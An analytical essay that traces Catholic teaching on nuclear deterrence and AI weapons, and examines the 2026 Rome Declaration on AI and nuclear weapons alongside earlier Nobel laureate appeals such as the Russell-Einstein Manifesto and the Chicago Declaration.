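It is less clear whether Francis changed the principle or only applied it. He seems to have weighed the same dangers as John Paul II and judged them differently. In 2017 he never mentioned the 1982 conditions, and most of his reasons would have applied just as well in 1982, when the Academy had already described the effects of a nuclear war and warned of accidents. One could still argue that he applied John Paul II's own test, and that the permission had lapsed because the nuclear-armed states had stopped moving towards disarmament. The American bishops had reasoned this way in 1998, but Francis did not make this argument in 2017. Some Catholic reporters were cautious at the time. Arocho Esteves, in *Peace, dialogue held hostage by nuclear weapons threat, pope says*,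 wrote only that Francis "seemed to indicate" that deterrence was no longer acceptable.

Francis removed most of the doubt in Japan two years later. In his Nagasaki speech, the *Address of the Holy Father on Nuclear Weapons* (2019), he said that possessing these weapons does not answer the human longing for security. At Hiroshima the same day, in *Meeting for Peace* (2019), he called possession "immoral" and added that he had already said so two years earlier, though he had not used that word about possession in 2017. According to iNFOnews, he improvised the line, but the Vatican put it in the official text.

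On the flight home, Francis told reporters that the teaching must go into the Catechism, whose passage on the death penalty he had revised the year before. He warned that an accident, or the madness of one government leader, could destroy humanity (*Press Conference on the Return Flight to Rome*, 2019). When a French journalist asked about self-defence, Francis replied that armed defence remained legitimate as a last resort.

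In his encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* (2020), Pope Francis called the elimination of nuclear weapons a moral and humanitarian imperative. This gave the goal the authority of an encyclical, though he did not repeat there that possessing the weapons is itself immoral.

The Academy returned to its 1982 declaration after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its members warned in a concept note that weapons on high alert might be launched by accident or through "cyber manipulation". INTERS, an online resource on science and religion, reproduces the note.

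### Catholic defenders of deterrence

Catholics were defending nuclear deterrence before Francis condemned it. While the American bishops were drafting their 1983 letter, a group of lay people and clergy wrote their own statement and asked more than 200 people to comment on it. It appeared as Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*, and the lay theologian Michael Novak was its main author.

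Novak argued that a government that keeps a deterrent intends above all never to have to use it, and that the weapons deter simply by existing. He also thought that a government would neglect its duty to protect innocent people if it gave up its deterrent while a hostile power kept one. The French bishops argued more narrowly in 1983 that threatening to use a weapon is not the same as using it.

Other Catholics replied that the intention is real. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that a deterrent works only if a government is actually prepared to fire. It cannot be a bluff, because thousands of officers have to train to carry out the order. They concluded that if killing a city's people is always wrong, so is standing ready to do it. They accepted that Western countries should therefore disarm even if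 the Soviet Union did not. Few governments could act on that conclusion, but the argument is hard to fault if one accepts its premise.

Francis's warning about accidents is a different reply because it does not depend on intention. A government that never wants to use its weapons may still fire them after a false alarm. This addresses Novak's main point more directly, but it makes the moral question one of probabilities. A defender of deterrence can answer that war between great powers would become more likely without it, and theology cannot establish which risk is larger.

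Francis's position is weaker on what a single government should do while its rivals stay armed. John XXIII and John Paul II both asked for simultaneous reductions. Francis condemned possession outright, but in these speeches he did not say how quickly one country would have to disarm, or what a Catholic on a missile crew should do in the meantime.

### The first documents on AI

The Vatican's work on AI began with civilian uses. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which deals with medical and scientific ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it with the Academy. They committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The commitments are voluntary and general enough that a company could sign without changing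 much. In July 2024 leaders of several world religions signed the Call in Hiroshima, which tied it symbolically to nuclear weapons.

In his peace message for 2024, Pope Francis asked governments to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. In June 2024, he told the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being, and asked them to ban autonomous weapons.

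*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note by the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture, supplied the philosophical reasoning. It distinguished between performing a task and understanding it. A computer may produce an answer that looks like a judgement, it argued, but only a human being is a moral agent who can answer for a decision. Autonomous weapons therefore lack the capacity for moral judgement that a decision to kill requires. The note also warned that such weapons make war easier to begin, which weakens the principle that force must be a last resort, and that AI weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity.

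### War in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV dated his encyclical 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the conditions of factory workers. Most of the new encyclical is about the ethics of developing AI and the concentration of technological power. The fifth chapter, *The Culture of Power and the Civilization of Love*, is about war.

Leo opens that chapter with the worry that technology cut off from ethics and responsibility could make decisions about life and death "more rapid and impersonal" and present force as "an immediate and viable option". Part of the danger he describes is psychological, since someone who must choose quickly and sees the victims only as data has less time and less reason to hesitate.

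His rule is that nobody may delegate the use of lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that it must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on "killer robots", treats this as a continuation of the Church's earlier position. The substance is close to what Francis told the G7, but its standing is different because no earlier encyclical had included the appeal, according to National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?*

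Leo's rule seems to exclude "opaque" processes as well as automated ones that can act without anyone's approval. This matters for nuclear weapons because a person may be in charge of an opaque system without being able to tell why it recommends what it does. Under the rule, it would not be enough for a president to give the launch order personally without any means of questioning the warning behind it. AI could still help with analysis, provided that human control remained effective. One could doubt whether a leader with less than ten minutes to decide has effective control even today, with no AI involved.

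Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* reports that Leo also questions whether the Church's just war framework remains valid in modern warfare. The framework allows a country to fight only if it faces lasting and grave harm, has tried every other means, has a serious prospect of success, and would not cause worse evils than it removes. The Catechism already notes that the power of modern weapons "weighs very heavily" in judging the last condition. Francis had raised similar doubts in *Fratelli Tutti*, and John XXIII had written in 1963 that war no longer made sense as a way to restore violated rights.

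These doubts also apply to deterrence. If no nuclear war could ever be just, a government that threatens one is threatening to do wrong.

### "Unarmed and disarming"

Leo used the phrase "unarmed and disarming" to describe the peace of the risen Christ in his first public words as pope, from the balcony of St Peter's on 8 May 2025. He made it the theme of his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, where "unarmed" refers to Christ's refusal to fight with weapons and "disarming" to the effect that goodness can have on an opponent. In the same message, he complained that political and military leaders were leaving decisions about life and death to machines. He also criticised nuclear deterrence for basing relations between countries on fear instead of law and trust, so he had not gone back to John Paul II's position.

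Francis had said at Hiroshima that "a true peace can only be an unarmed peace", a clear precedent for the first half of Leo's phrase "unarmed and disarming". The word "disarming" adds a claim about how others will respond, which is much harder to defend as a prediction about governments than as a statement of faith.

Leo applied the same language to AI when he presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026. In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he said that AI needs to be "disarmed", and that he had deliberately chosen a strong word. He recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and said that every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. He said AI should likewise be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". The speakers he thanked included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

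The comparison with nuclear disarmament is loose, because Leo did not want to get rid of AI. "Disarming" AI in this sense means changing the purposes it serves and who has a say over it. Leo compared AI to nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone, and told his audience not to fear AI. His examples went beyond weapons that people can hardly control to include algorithms that deny people health care, jobs or security on the basis of biased data.

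An idea this broad can appeal both to people who build AI and to people who want to restrict it, but it gives governments little guidance about which systems to ban. Leo also did not ask in the speech for a pause or slowdown in AI development. He said the Church had no technical answers and did not want to displace the experts.

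## What does the Rome Declaration say?

The Rome Declaration is about three pages long. It consists of a preamble, six principles and a closing line from the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. The participants took the subtitle, "Toward an Unarmed and Disarming Peace", from Leo XIV. They also asked for a slowdown in AI, which he had not done when he presented *Magnifica Humanitas*.

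### The preamble

The Rome Declaration argues that the world missed a chance to avoid "a permanent dynamic of fear" while scientists were first developing nuclear weapons. The participants see a similar danger in AI.

Part of that danger comes from AI inside nuclear systems, which the participants think leaves people little time for judgement in a crisis or even replaces that judgement. They also see dangers outside those systems. They expect AI to cause mass job losses and sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states, and they warn that it strengthens cyberattacks on civilian and strategic infrastructure. It also makes information warfare easier, which they see as a threat to arms control because governments that cannot agree on facts will not trust each other enough to negotiate or verify agreements. They worry, too, that a few countries and companies control the most advanced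 AI and have little incentive to cooperate.

The Rome Declaration gives no evidence for these claims, which is normal in a declaration, but some need it more than others. The claim about decision time is too simple. Even without AI, a US president had less than ten minutes to decide, and software that confirmed or dismissed a warning faster could in principle leave more time. The weakest claim is that job losses add to nuclear danger, since the declaration does not explain why economic competition would make nuclear war more likely.

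The preamble ends by addressing nuclear deterrence. The participants reject the belief that "lasting security" can come from fear or the permanent threat of mutual destruction, and they add that security cannot rest on mutual destruction "indefinitely". Both statements are about the long run. The participants do not repeat Francis's outright condemnation, in 2017, of possessing nuclear weapons. Someone who shared John Paul II's 1982 view that deterrence was tolerable for the time being could sign this preamble. That may have helped such a mixed group agree, though it is impossible to tell whether the drafters intended it.

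### The demands

The table lists the main demands in the order of the six principles, using the text that the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly released through the Elders.

| Principle | Demand | Addressee | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disarming the next arms race | Share AI's benefits, promote useful applications and hold back the most destabilising ones | Governments, frontier AI developers, researchers, the "international community" | "we call on" |
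| 2. Responsible development | Publish the principles that guide AI models and accept liability for following them | AI developers | "should" |
| | No fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it | Organisations and governments | "no organisation should", "no government should" |
| 3. Responsible use of AI | No automated final decision to launch | Nobody named | "should never" |
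| | A treaty against reckless integration | Nobody named | "we call for" |
| | Stop malicious use of AI in attacks on nuclear infrastructure | "We" | "must" |
| | Fail-safe reviews | Nuclear states | "must" |
| 4. Responsible governance | Shared mechanisms that enable a coordinated slowdown | Governments, corporations, international organisations | "we call on" |
| | The UN's scientific panel on AI | Nobody named | "we support" |
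| | Research and dialogue on new institutions | Nobody named | "we call for" |
| 5. Responsible leadership | Education and a role for young people | Nobody named | "must" |
| | A digital commons | Nobody named | "we call for" |
| 6. Nuclear disarmament | Negotiations leading to elimination | Nobody named | "we call for" |
| | Stop expanding arsenals, resume talks, meet legal obligations | Nuclear-armed states | "we call on" |
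| | Lower alert levels, extend decision time, move away from launch on warning | "States" | "should" |
| | Policies that make first use less likely | "Nuclear nations" | "must" |

The strength of the verb is a poor guide to a demand's importance. The declaration uses "must" for media literacy for the young but only "should" for lowering alert levels, which would force Russia and the United States to change how they plan for war. It never uses "shall", the verb that treaty drafters normally use for an obligation. The column of addressees is more informative. Several of the largest demands, including the AI treaty and the elimination of nuclear weapons, have no named addressee, so no particular government can be said to have ignored them.

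### Principles 1 and 2: restraint by governments and developers

Under the first principle, the participants want "benefit-sharing mechanisms". They presumably mean that countries without leading AI companies would receive part of the gains and so have less reason to race, but they do not say what anyone would share. They also want restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications" but do not list any. One candidate is AI that finds and continuously tracks another country's nuclear forces, which Kimball (2026) warned about in his speech on the Assembly's opening day, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. A government that fears losing its weapons this way might fire first in a crisis or build more of them. The treaty proposed under principle 3 would probably not cover such tracking, because it concerns AI in nuclear command, control and launch systems. The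 phrase "most destabilizing applications" is the only part of the declaration that clearly could.

The first principle ends with the line most newspapers quoted, "we must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary by researcher Nikita Gryazin, accepts that the two races belong together but points out that they need different instruments. Governments can count warheads and eventually eliminate them, but AI is a general-purpose technology that armed forces already use for intelligence, planning and cyber operations, and nobody proposes to eliminate it.

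The second principle begins with transparency. Developers should publish the principles that guide how their models behave, and should be liable if the models depart from them. But a company that published detailed, demanding principles would expose itself to more claims than one that published generalities. The participants partly guard against this by adding that AI should conform to "humanity's interests, including international law and respect for human rights", but they do not say who would judge whether it does.

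The principle also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. It says that no organisation should start this process, and no government should allow it, if it is "fully-automated" and nobody has "the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt" it.

Both conditions leave companies a good deal of room. The participants do not say how much human involvement is enough, so a company whose researchers approve each new training run could say that its process is not fully automated, even if AI does nearly all the work in between. A company could also automate the whole cycle if it had a way to monitor and stop it. It might still not understand the process, for example if it recorded everything its AI agents did but lacked the people to read the records. Principle 2 does not require an outside body to check any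 of this, so a company could certify itself, although principle 4 recommends external evaluations.

Aleteia summarised this clause as a ban on fully automated AI that nobody can monitor or halt, but the original applies only to AI that improves AI. Even this narrower clause may matter soon. Clarke reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned on 29 July that they "could be close to automating AI research".

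### Principle 3: the launch decision

The declaration's clearest rule is that "an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon." This covers any automated system, including a simple electrical trigger with no AI, but the treaty the participants propose in the next sentence covers only AI.

The rule covers only the "final decision", so machines could still assess the warning and propose responses as long as a person gave the order. Three nuclear-armed states had already promised more. Kimball quotes a 2022 working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that commitment to warning and advice.

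The participants seem to leave those earlier steps to the treaty, which would prohibit "the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems "so that meaningful human control is maintained". Lawyers usually call people reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason. By that definition, the treaty would still allow careful integration, and every government would describe its own integration as careful. The reference to human control clarifies the ban a little, because it suggests that integration becomes reckless when people lose control. But the participants define neither "reckless" nor "meaningful human control".

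Three imaginary systems show how much this leaves open.

Suppose early-warning software sorts satellite and radar data and discards signals it classifies as harmless. The software doesn't decide whether to launch, so the rule on final decisions allows it. The treaty would probably allow it too if the warning crew could still see the original data and check the result. The filter would be harder to defend if the crew could not reconstruct why it had dismissed one signal and passed on another, because the president would then be making the final decision using information that nobody could check.

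Suppose an AI adviser gives the president a list of retaliatory options with its preferred one at the top. The rule also allows this, because the president still chooses. Kimball told the Assembly about something similar, a menu of countermoves that algorithms devise for people with little time to act. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. A president with a few minutes left might take the first item on the list. Whether the treaty would prohibit such an adviser depends on how its drafters interpret "reckless".

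An automatic launch system that fired whenever its sensors reported an attack, without human approval, would plainly break the rule. It is less clear whether a leader would break it by switching the system on during a crisis and setting the conditions for firing. The leader's lawyers could argue that switching it on was the final decision. The better reading is that the system makes the final decision, because it determines whether an attack has happened, which the leader could not have known in advance. A treaty would have to address this case, which the participants did not.

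The rule also sensibly bars machines from launching nuclear weapons but not from blocking a launch. Its wording therefore permits the automated "tripwires" that Kimball wants states to install, which would stop any step towards nuclear use unless a human had approved it.

His speech made more specific proposals that would settle most of these cases. He said that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that nobody should use AI-assisted software to select targets for war plans or to choose new ones during a nuclear war. These rules would allow the filter if it were isolated, ban the adviser if it chose targets, and ban the automatic launcher outright. The participants heard these proposals two days before they released the declaration, but adopted neither. Perhaps some of them objected, or perhaps "reckless" was the word that 200 people could accept.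 The vaguer word could cover future uses of AI that no list drawn up in 2026 would include, but it is not enough for a treaty, which has to specify what a government may not do.

The rest of principle 3 is about attacks on nuclear systems. The participants say that nuclear states "must" carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a state checks its own nuclear forces for ways someone could use them by mistake or without authority. But they give these reviews a narrower purpose than usual, which is to make the forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". That phrase describes an intruder, so a state could complete the review without checking whether its own authorised AI might misread a flock of birds or a rocket test. The European Leadership Network commentary recommends a wider review that would also examine whether somebody is still clearly responsible for each decision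 and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. States would repeat it as the technology changed. Gryazin presents this as an interpretation of the declaration, but it seems closer to an improvement on it.

### Principles 4 and 5: slowing AI and preparing the young

The most unusual part of the Rome Declaration is its cautiously worded request for a slowdown. The declaration asks governments, corporations and international organisations to set up joint arrangements that would "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". Its examples are verification and thorough testing of AI, both by the developers themselves and by outsiders.

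Because the demand is to "enable" a slowdown, a government that helped to set up a verification system would meet it even if no company then slowed down. "Coordinated" means that no company has to slow down alone, so each can keep going at full speed while it waits for its competitors. The participants give no target speed, no level of capability at which the slowdown should start and no date for it to end, and they do not ask for a pause. The demand is weaker than headlines about laureates calling for slower AI suggest, but it avoids the objection that a slowdown nobody can verify would only reward cheats.

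The other two requests under principle 4 are even weaker. The participants "support" the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations has already created. They also call for research and dialogue "to propose new institutional pathways" for governing AI internationally. Before a new institution could exist, somebody would have to do the research and make a proposal, and governments would have to accept it.

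The fifth principle concerns education, mentorship and the participation of young people from all regions. It opens by saying that the next generation of leaders will "likely" solve these problems, which fits badly with principle 1, where the participants urge governments and developers to act now "while the choice remains ours". If AI is developing as fast as the preamble claims, today's students may become leaders too late to solve them. The European Leadership Network commentary supports the emphasis on young people but calls for them to have access to policymakers and opportunities to test technical findings against political realities.

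Principle 5 also contains the declaration's most confusing request, for a digital commons that would gather data to advance "understanding and action for nuclear weapons" and other dangers, including ungoverned AI. The participants surely meant action against these dangers. They have not explained who would run the commons, what data it would hold or how it would reduce the dangers.

### Principle 6: nuclear disarmament

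The Declaration's last principle, nuclear disarmament, gets the longest and most concrete treatment. IPPNW's press release focused on this principle and presented the Assembly as a call for nuclear abolition, with AI adding urgency. Clarke's article in an arms control journal began with the proposed AI treaty. Both accounts are fair, since the text supports either emphasis.

The Rome Declaration mainly calls for "urgent, sustained, and good-faith negotiations" that would lead to the elimination of nuclear weapons "within an agreed and time-bound framework". "Time-bound" goes beyond Article VI of the NPT, which sets no deadline. But the declaration does not propose a date, and because states would have to agree on the framework, each nuclear-armed state could hold out for a distant deadline or refuse to agree at all. Elimination would also have to be "verifiable and irreversible", which rules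 out simply storing warheads where a government could quickly put them back into service.

Though its wording is modest, the Rome Declaration calls for both negotiations and urgency, which the nuclear powers had refused less than two months earlier. At the NPT review conference that ended in May, according to Kimball, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states removed every passage that would have committed them to begin "negotiations on disarmament" or even to pursue discussions on an "urgent" basis. The last draft referred to "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

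The Rome Declaration combines the long-term aim of abolishing nuclear weapons with measures that states could take sooner. These include lower alert levels, more time for decisions, a move away from launch on warning, better crisis communications and an end to cyber operations against nuclear command and control. None of these measures depends on AI, and most would reduce the danger of a false alarm, whether a person or a computer caused it. A government that rejected abolition could still adopt all of them.

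The participants ask for less than they might have on two points. They want states to strengthen the "norms embodied in" the TPNW but do not ask any state to join it. They also want policies that reduce "the likelihood of first use", whereas in 1982 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences asked every country to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

### What is missing

The declaration sets no deadlines for its demands and no date for another meeting. It also creates no secretariat or committee to follow up on the demands. This matters most for the AI treaty, because nobody has the job of drafting it or finding a government to sponsor it.

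The declaration does not define human control, which is surprising because the participants discussed the problem repeatedly. The European Leadership Network commentary, published eleven days later, proposed a minimum standard in one sentence: decision-makers must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. That standard is debatable, especially the requirement for time, but a standard like it in the declaration would have given governments something to accept or reject.

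The declaration also doesn't mention autonomous weapons, although Pugwash lists them among the subjects speakers covered. A drone that selects and attacks people without human approval falls outside principle 3, which is only about nuclear weapons. At most, it could count as one of the "most destabilizing applications" in principle 1.

The Rome Declaration also names no country or company. That probably made it easier to adopt, but it means Russia and the United States, which hold most of the world's warheads, receive the same requests as North Korea.

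### Different titles and different wordings

The declaration is titled *Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. It does not cover autonomous weapons, though news coverage could easily have led readers to think it did. Castellano Lubov's report for Vatican News used a title of more than 25 words that mentioned autonomous weapons and was close to the one the organisers had announced beforehand. Angelus News repeated that title. A later summary of Castellano Lubov's report wrongly stated that the signatories had called for cooperation on autonomous weapons.

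Other reports added claims that are not in the text. IPS News wrote that the declaration calls for international cooperation based on human dignity and rejects leaving AI solely to military or commercial interests. Both ideas fit the encyclical, but the declaration contains neither, nor does it use the word "dignity". In *Rom*, a report for the Austrian agency Kathpress, Bartonitschek wrote that Cardinal Reina said the signatories had committed themselves to preventing AI from authorising or autonomously activating nuclear weapons. But the signatories say only what should never happen, and they have no power to prevent it. Reina and some of the reporters may have worked from an earlier draft or briefing notes, which would explain why their descriptions differ from the text in similar ways.

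The declaration circulates in at least three versions with the same six principles. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's first release has the misspelled encyclical title and the clause on strategic stability that later disappeared. Its launch rule is that the final decision "should never be made by an automated system". The version on the Elders' website rearranges this sentence without changing its meaning. It also drops the word "progressively" from the request to reduce the likelihood of first use. Aleteia was already quoting the revised launch rule on 21 July.

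British Pugwash has published another version, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026). It has the revised wording but omits the subtitle and the closing sentence, "Our survival and the survival of future generations are at stake." The only substantive difference between the versions is the removal of the reference to strategic stability. It is unclear which wording the laureates signed on 16 July.

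### Legal standing

The Rome Declaration is not binding, and no government adopted it, not even the Holy See, which hosted the meeting and can sign treaties. The former presidents and ministers who took part could speak only for themselves. The participants write that they "adopt the following principles", a phrase familiar from United Nations documents, but here it means only that they agreed to them.

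Even a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution has more official weight than the declaration, because governments vote on it. The General Assembly passed one on this subject on 1 December 2025. Kimball quotes its request that nuclear-weapon states publish policies under which AI in their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Initiating a decision comes earlier in the process than the declaration's "final decision", so diplomats who want strict language already have a better text to work from.

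In principle 6, the participants ask nuclear-armed states to "fulfill their obligations and commitments under international law". This is the closest the Declaration comes to binding law. For the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, those obligations include the duty to pursue disarmament under the NPT, which predates the Assembly and does not depend on the Declaration.

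## How does the declaration compare with earlier Nobel laureates' appeals?

The Rome Declaration follows a series of appeals that began in July 1955, and some of its wording comes from them. The first appeals asked governments to give up war, while the recent ones are mainly about nuclear weapons. The Rome Declaration is the first in the series to make demands of AI companies.

| Appeal | Date | Signatories | Main demand | Audience |
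|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto | 9 July 1955 | 11, including 9 laureates | settle all disputes peacefully | scientists, the public, governments |
| First Mainau Declaration | 15 July 1955 | 18 laureates, later 52 | renounce force as a final resort | political leaders in East and West |
| Mainau Declaration 2024 | 5 July 2024 | 30 laureates, later 104 | never use nuclear weapons again | people and leaders of the world |
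| Chicago Declaration | 16 July 2025 | 13 laureates and 40 experts, later 129 and 44 | 14 steps to reduce nuclear risk | mostly governments |
| Lindau appeal | 1 July 2026 | three speakers, no new text | four of the Chicago steps | governments, 600 young scientists |
| Rome Declaration | 16 July 2026 | more than a dozen laureates | an AI treaty, nuclear disarmament, an AI slowdown | governments, AI developers |

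### The two appeals of 1955

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, warned of nuclear war in a BBC broadcast on 23 December 1954. He suggested that neutral countries set up an inquiry into the effects of such a war. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account based on Russell's papers, he soon decided on a declaration by a few eminent scientists instead. He looked for signatories with differing politics so that people on both sides of the Cold War could accept it. Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died in April 1955, and Russell presented the text in London on 9 July.

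Russell and Einstein (1955) argued in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* that a ban on nuclear weapons would not be enough. The hope that war could safely continue without modern weapons was "illusory", they wrote, because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as fighting broke out. They would still welcome an agreement to renounce the weapons, "though only as a first step", because it would ease tension and the fear of a surprise attack. In their resolution, they asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle every dispute peacefully.

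Two of the 11 signatories added reservations. One of them, the American geneticist Hermann Muller, wanted any renunciation of nuclear weapons to come with a balanced reduction of all other arms, presumably because nuclear disarmament alone would favour whichever side had the larger army.

The manifesto began with a request for scientists to hold a conference on the danger. Twenty-two participants from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. That meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences, which helped organise the 2026 Assembly.

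Six days after Russell's press conference, 18 laureates issued a similar warning on Mainau, an island in Lake Constance where the yearly Lindau meeting traditionally ends. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. The Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war* credits Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover nuclear fission in 1938 and was appalled by what it led to. According to Google Arts & Culture, the physicist Werner Heisenberg had the laureates in nuclear research invited. Both accounts can be right if Heisenberg gathered the guests and Hahn drafted the text with the physicist Max Born. Archivportal-D's *Mainauer Kundgebung* (1955), an archive record of the signed original, confirms that Born and Muller signed both this text and Russell's.

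*Mainau Declaration*, a reference article, contains the full text of the laureates' appeal. The laureates wrote that they saw "with horror" that science was giving mankind the means to destroy itself. They granted that fear of the weapons might be keeping the peace, but thought it was a delusion to expect this to last. They also doubted that small wars would stay conventional, since a country in extreme danger would use any weapon it had. They concluded that all nations must renounce force "as a final resort" or "cease to exist".

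Neither appeal gave governments a practical programme. Both were meant to change how leaders thought about war, and they relied on the standing of the scientists behind them. Russell and Einstein wrote that the experts who knew most were "the most gloomy", whatever their politics.

### Mainau in 2024

Laureates at Lindau returned to the subject on 5 July 2024, when thirty winners of the physics and chemistry prizes signed the *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, 2024). Brian Schmidt and David Gross had helped initiate the warning, which is about 200 words long. By late September, the declaration had 104 signatories, including laureates in medicine, economics, literature and peace.

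The signatories repeated the 1955 warning that nations would "cease to exist", but asked them only to ensure that nobody used nuclear weapons again, rather than to renounce force. A government that believes in deterrence could agree to that and keep its arsenal, because it already claims to hold the weapons to prevent their use. The text does not mention AI or call for disarmament.

It also overstates the increase in the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The signatories wrote that this number had increased tenfold since 1955, along with the number of warheads and their destructive power. Three countries had tested a weapon by July 1955 and nine have them today, so the number of countries has only tripled.

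### The Chicago Declaration

Schmidt and Gross wanted to follow the warning with practical proposals. With Daniel Holz, they suggested a conference at the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met there from 14 to 16 July 2025. The last day was the 80th anniversary of the Trinity test, the first explosion of a nuclear weapon.

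The result was *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), also called the Chicago Declaration. Most of the people who later brought the project to Rome were already involved. Gross, Schmidt, Holz, Karen Hallberg of Pugwash and Juan Manuel Santos sat on the organising committee, and Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi spoke at the public session.

Reports disagree about how many recommendations the group made. Pugwash counts nine. UChicago News and James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Experts Join Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) count 13, and the organisers' own website counts 14. The text has nine paragraphs of recommendations, which contain 14 separate requests beginning with some form of "we call on":

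1. **Nuclear testing (one request).** All states should reaffirm their moratorium on test explosions and help to bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force.
2. **Arms control (three).** Russia and the United States should negotiate a successor to New START, keep to its limits meanwhile and widen their talks to cover their full arsenals. China should begin talks on its growing arsenal. All states should discuss how to reduce nuclear risks.
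3. **AI and human decisions (three).** States should discuss the implications of AI and other new technologies. Nuclear-armed states should strengthen human control and allow more time for decisions. They should also involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons.
4. **Missile defence (one).** China, Russia and the United States should forgo "massive investments" in it.
5. **Space (one).** All nations should reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty and update it.
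6. **Crisis communications (one).** Nuclear-armed states should expand their secure lines to each other and talk more often about preventing crises.
7. **The NPT (two).** Every nation should recommit to the treaty and condemn the spread of nuclear weapons, even to allies. All states should support nuclear diplomacy and its institutions.
8. **Research (one).** States should fund studies of the effects of nuclear war and support a UN scientific panel on the subject.
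9. **Public pressure (one).** Scientists, academics, civil society and religious communities should press leaders to act.

Thirteen of the 14 requests are for governments and the last is for everyone else, which probably explains the count of 13. Pugwash seems to have counted paragraphs. None of these totals includes a fifteenth demand, which uses a different verb: all nuclear-weapon states "must" hold talks without preconditions.

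The testing request came first partly because of the anniversary, but it was also timely. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the test-ban treaty, told the conference that nine countries had still not ratified it, including the United States, Russia and China. He warned in particular of the danger of a major nuclear power resuming tests, according to CBS News' *Nobel Laureates, experts gather at University of Chicago* (2025).

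Kanuparthi's *Primer on Nuclear Declaration*, a guide on the organisers' website, explains the request on missile defence, which may seem odd because it asks governments not to protect their people. A country that thinks it can stop most of the missiles fired in retaliation may be more willing to strike first, and its rivals will build more missiles to get through its defences. A 1972 treaty therefore limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors each, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

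When the group released the declaration, 13 laureates and 40 experts had signed it. By autumn, 129 laureates, 39 of them physicists, and 44 nuclear experts had signed, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025). The Lindau organisers still put the number of laureates at 129 in July 2026, so support appears to have stopped growing after the first few months.

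Most of these laureates won their prizes for work unrelated to nuclear weapons. The Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War describes them on its website as a "stand-in for the world's collective conscience". Russell and Einstein instead based their claim to authority on what scientists knew. The Chicago organisers compensated for the laureates' limited nuclear expertise by bringing in three times as many nuclear experts as laureates.

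### What the Chicago group asked for on AI

The Chicago signatories treated AI as one of several nuclear dangers. They asked for "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of the command systems in every nuclear-armed state. "Enhanced" implies that people should have more control than they have now, and the request covers the whole system, including warning, communications and the order to launch. Neither the signatories nor the Rome participants a year later defined "meaningful".

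They were clearer that leaders should have more time, both to determine whether the information they receive is reliable and to judge whether using force would be wise. These are separate tasks, since a president might receive an accurate warning and still need time to decide against retaliating.

The signatories also asked for a "two-person rule" because human beings are fallible. The rule would mean little if the second person were "involved" only by being consulted, because a US president can already take advice before giving an order. Kanuparthi makes clear that the rule targets sole authority to order a launch. Fargnoli's participant account, *Chicago Nuclear Weapons Conference*, likewise interprets the request as a call for "dual authority". On that reading, a second person would have to agree, and the United States would have to change its launch procedure. The rule would also guard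 against a leader ordering a nuclear attack on impulse, a danger unrelated to AI.

The Chicago group did not ask for an AI treaty. Kanuparthi argues against relying on one, because AI changes so quickly that "treaties will not be able to keep up". Her guide recommends continuing talks between governments, partly to keep governments from "recklessly" building AI into nuclear systems. A year later, the Rome participants shared the concern about recklessness but asked for a treaty against it. They did not answer her objection, though a treaty with regular reviews might meet it.

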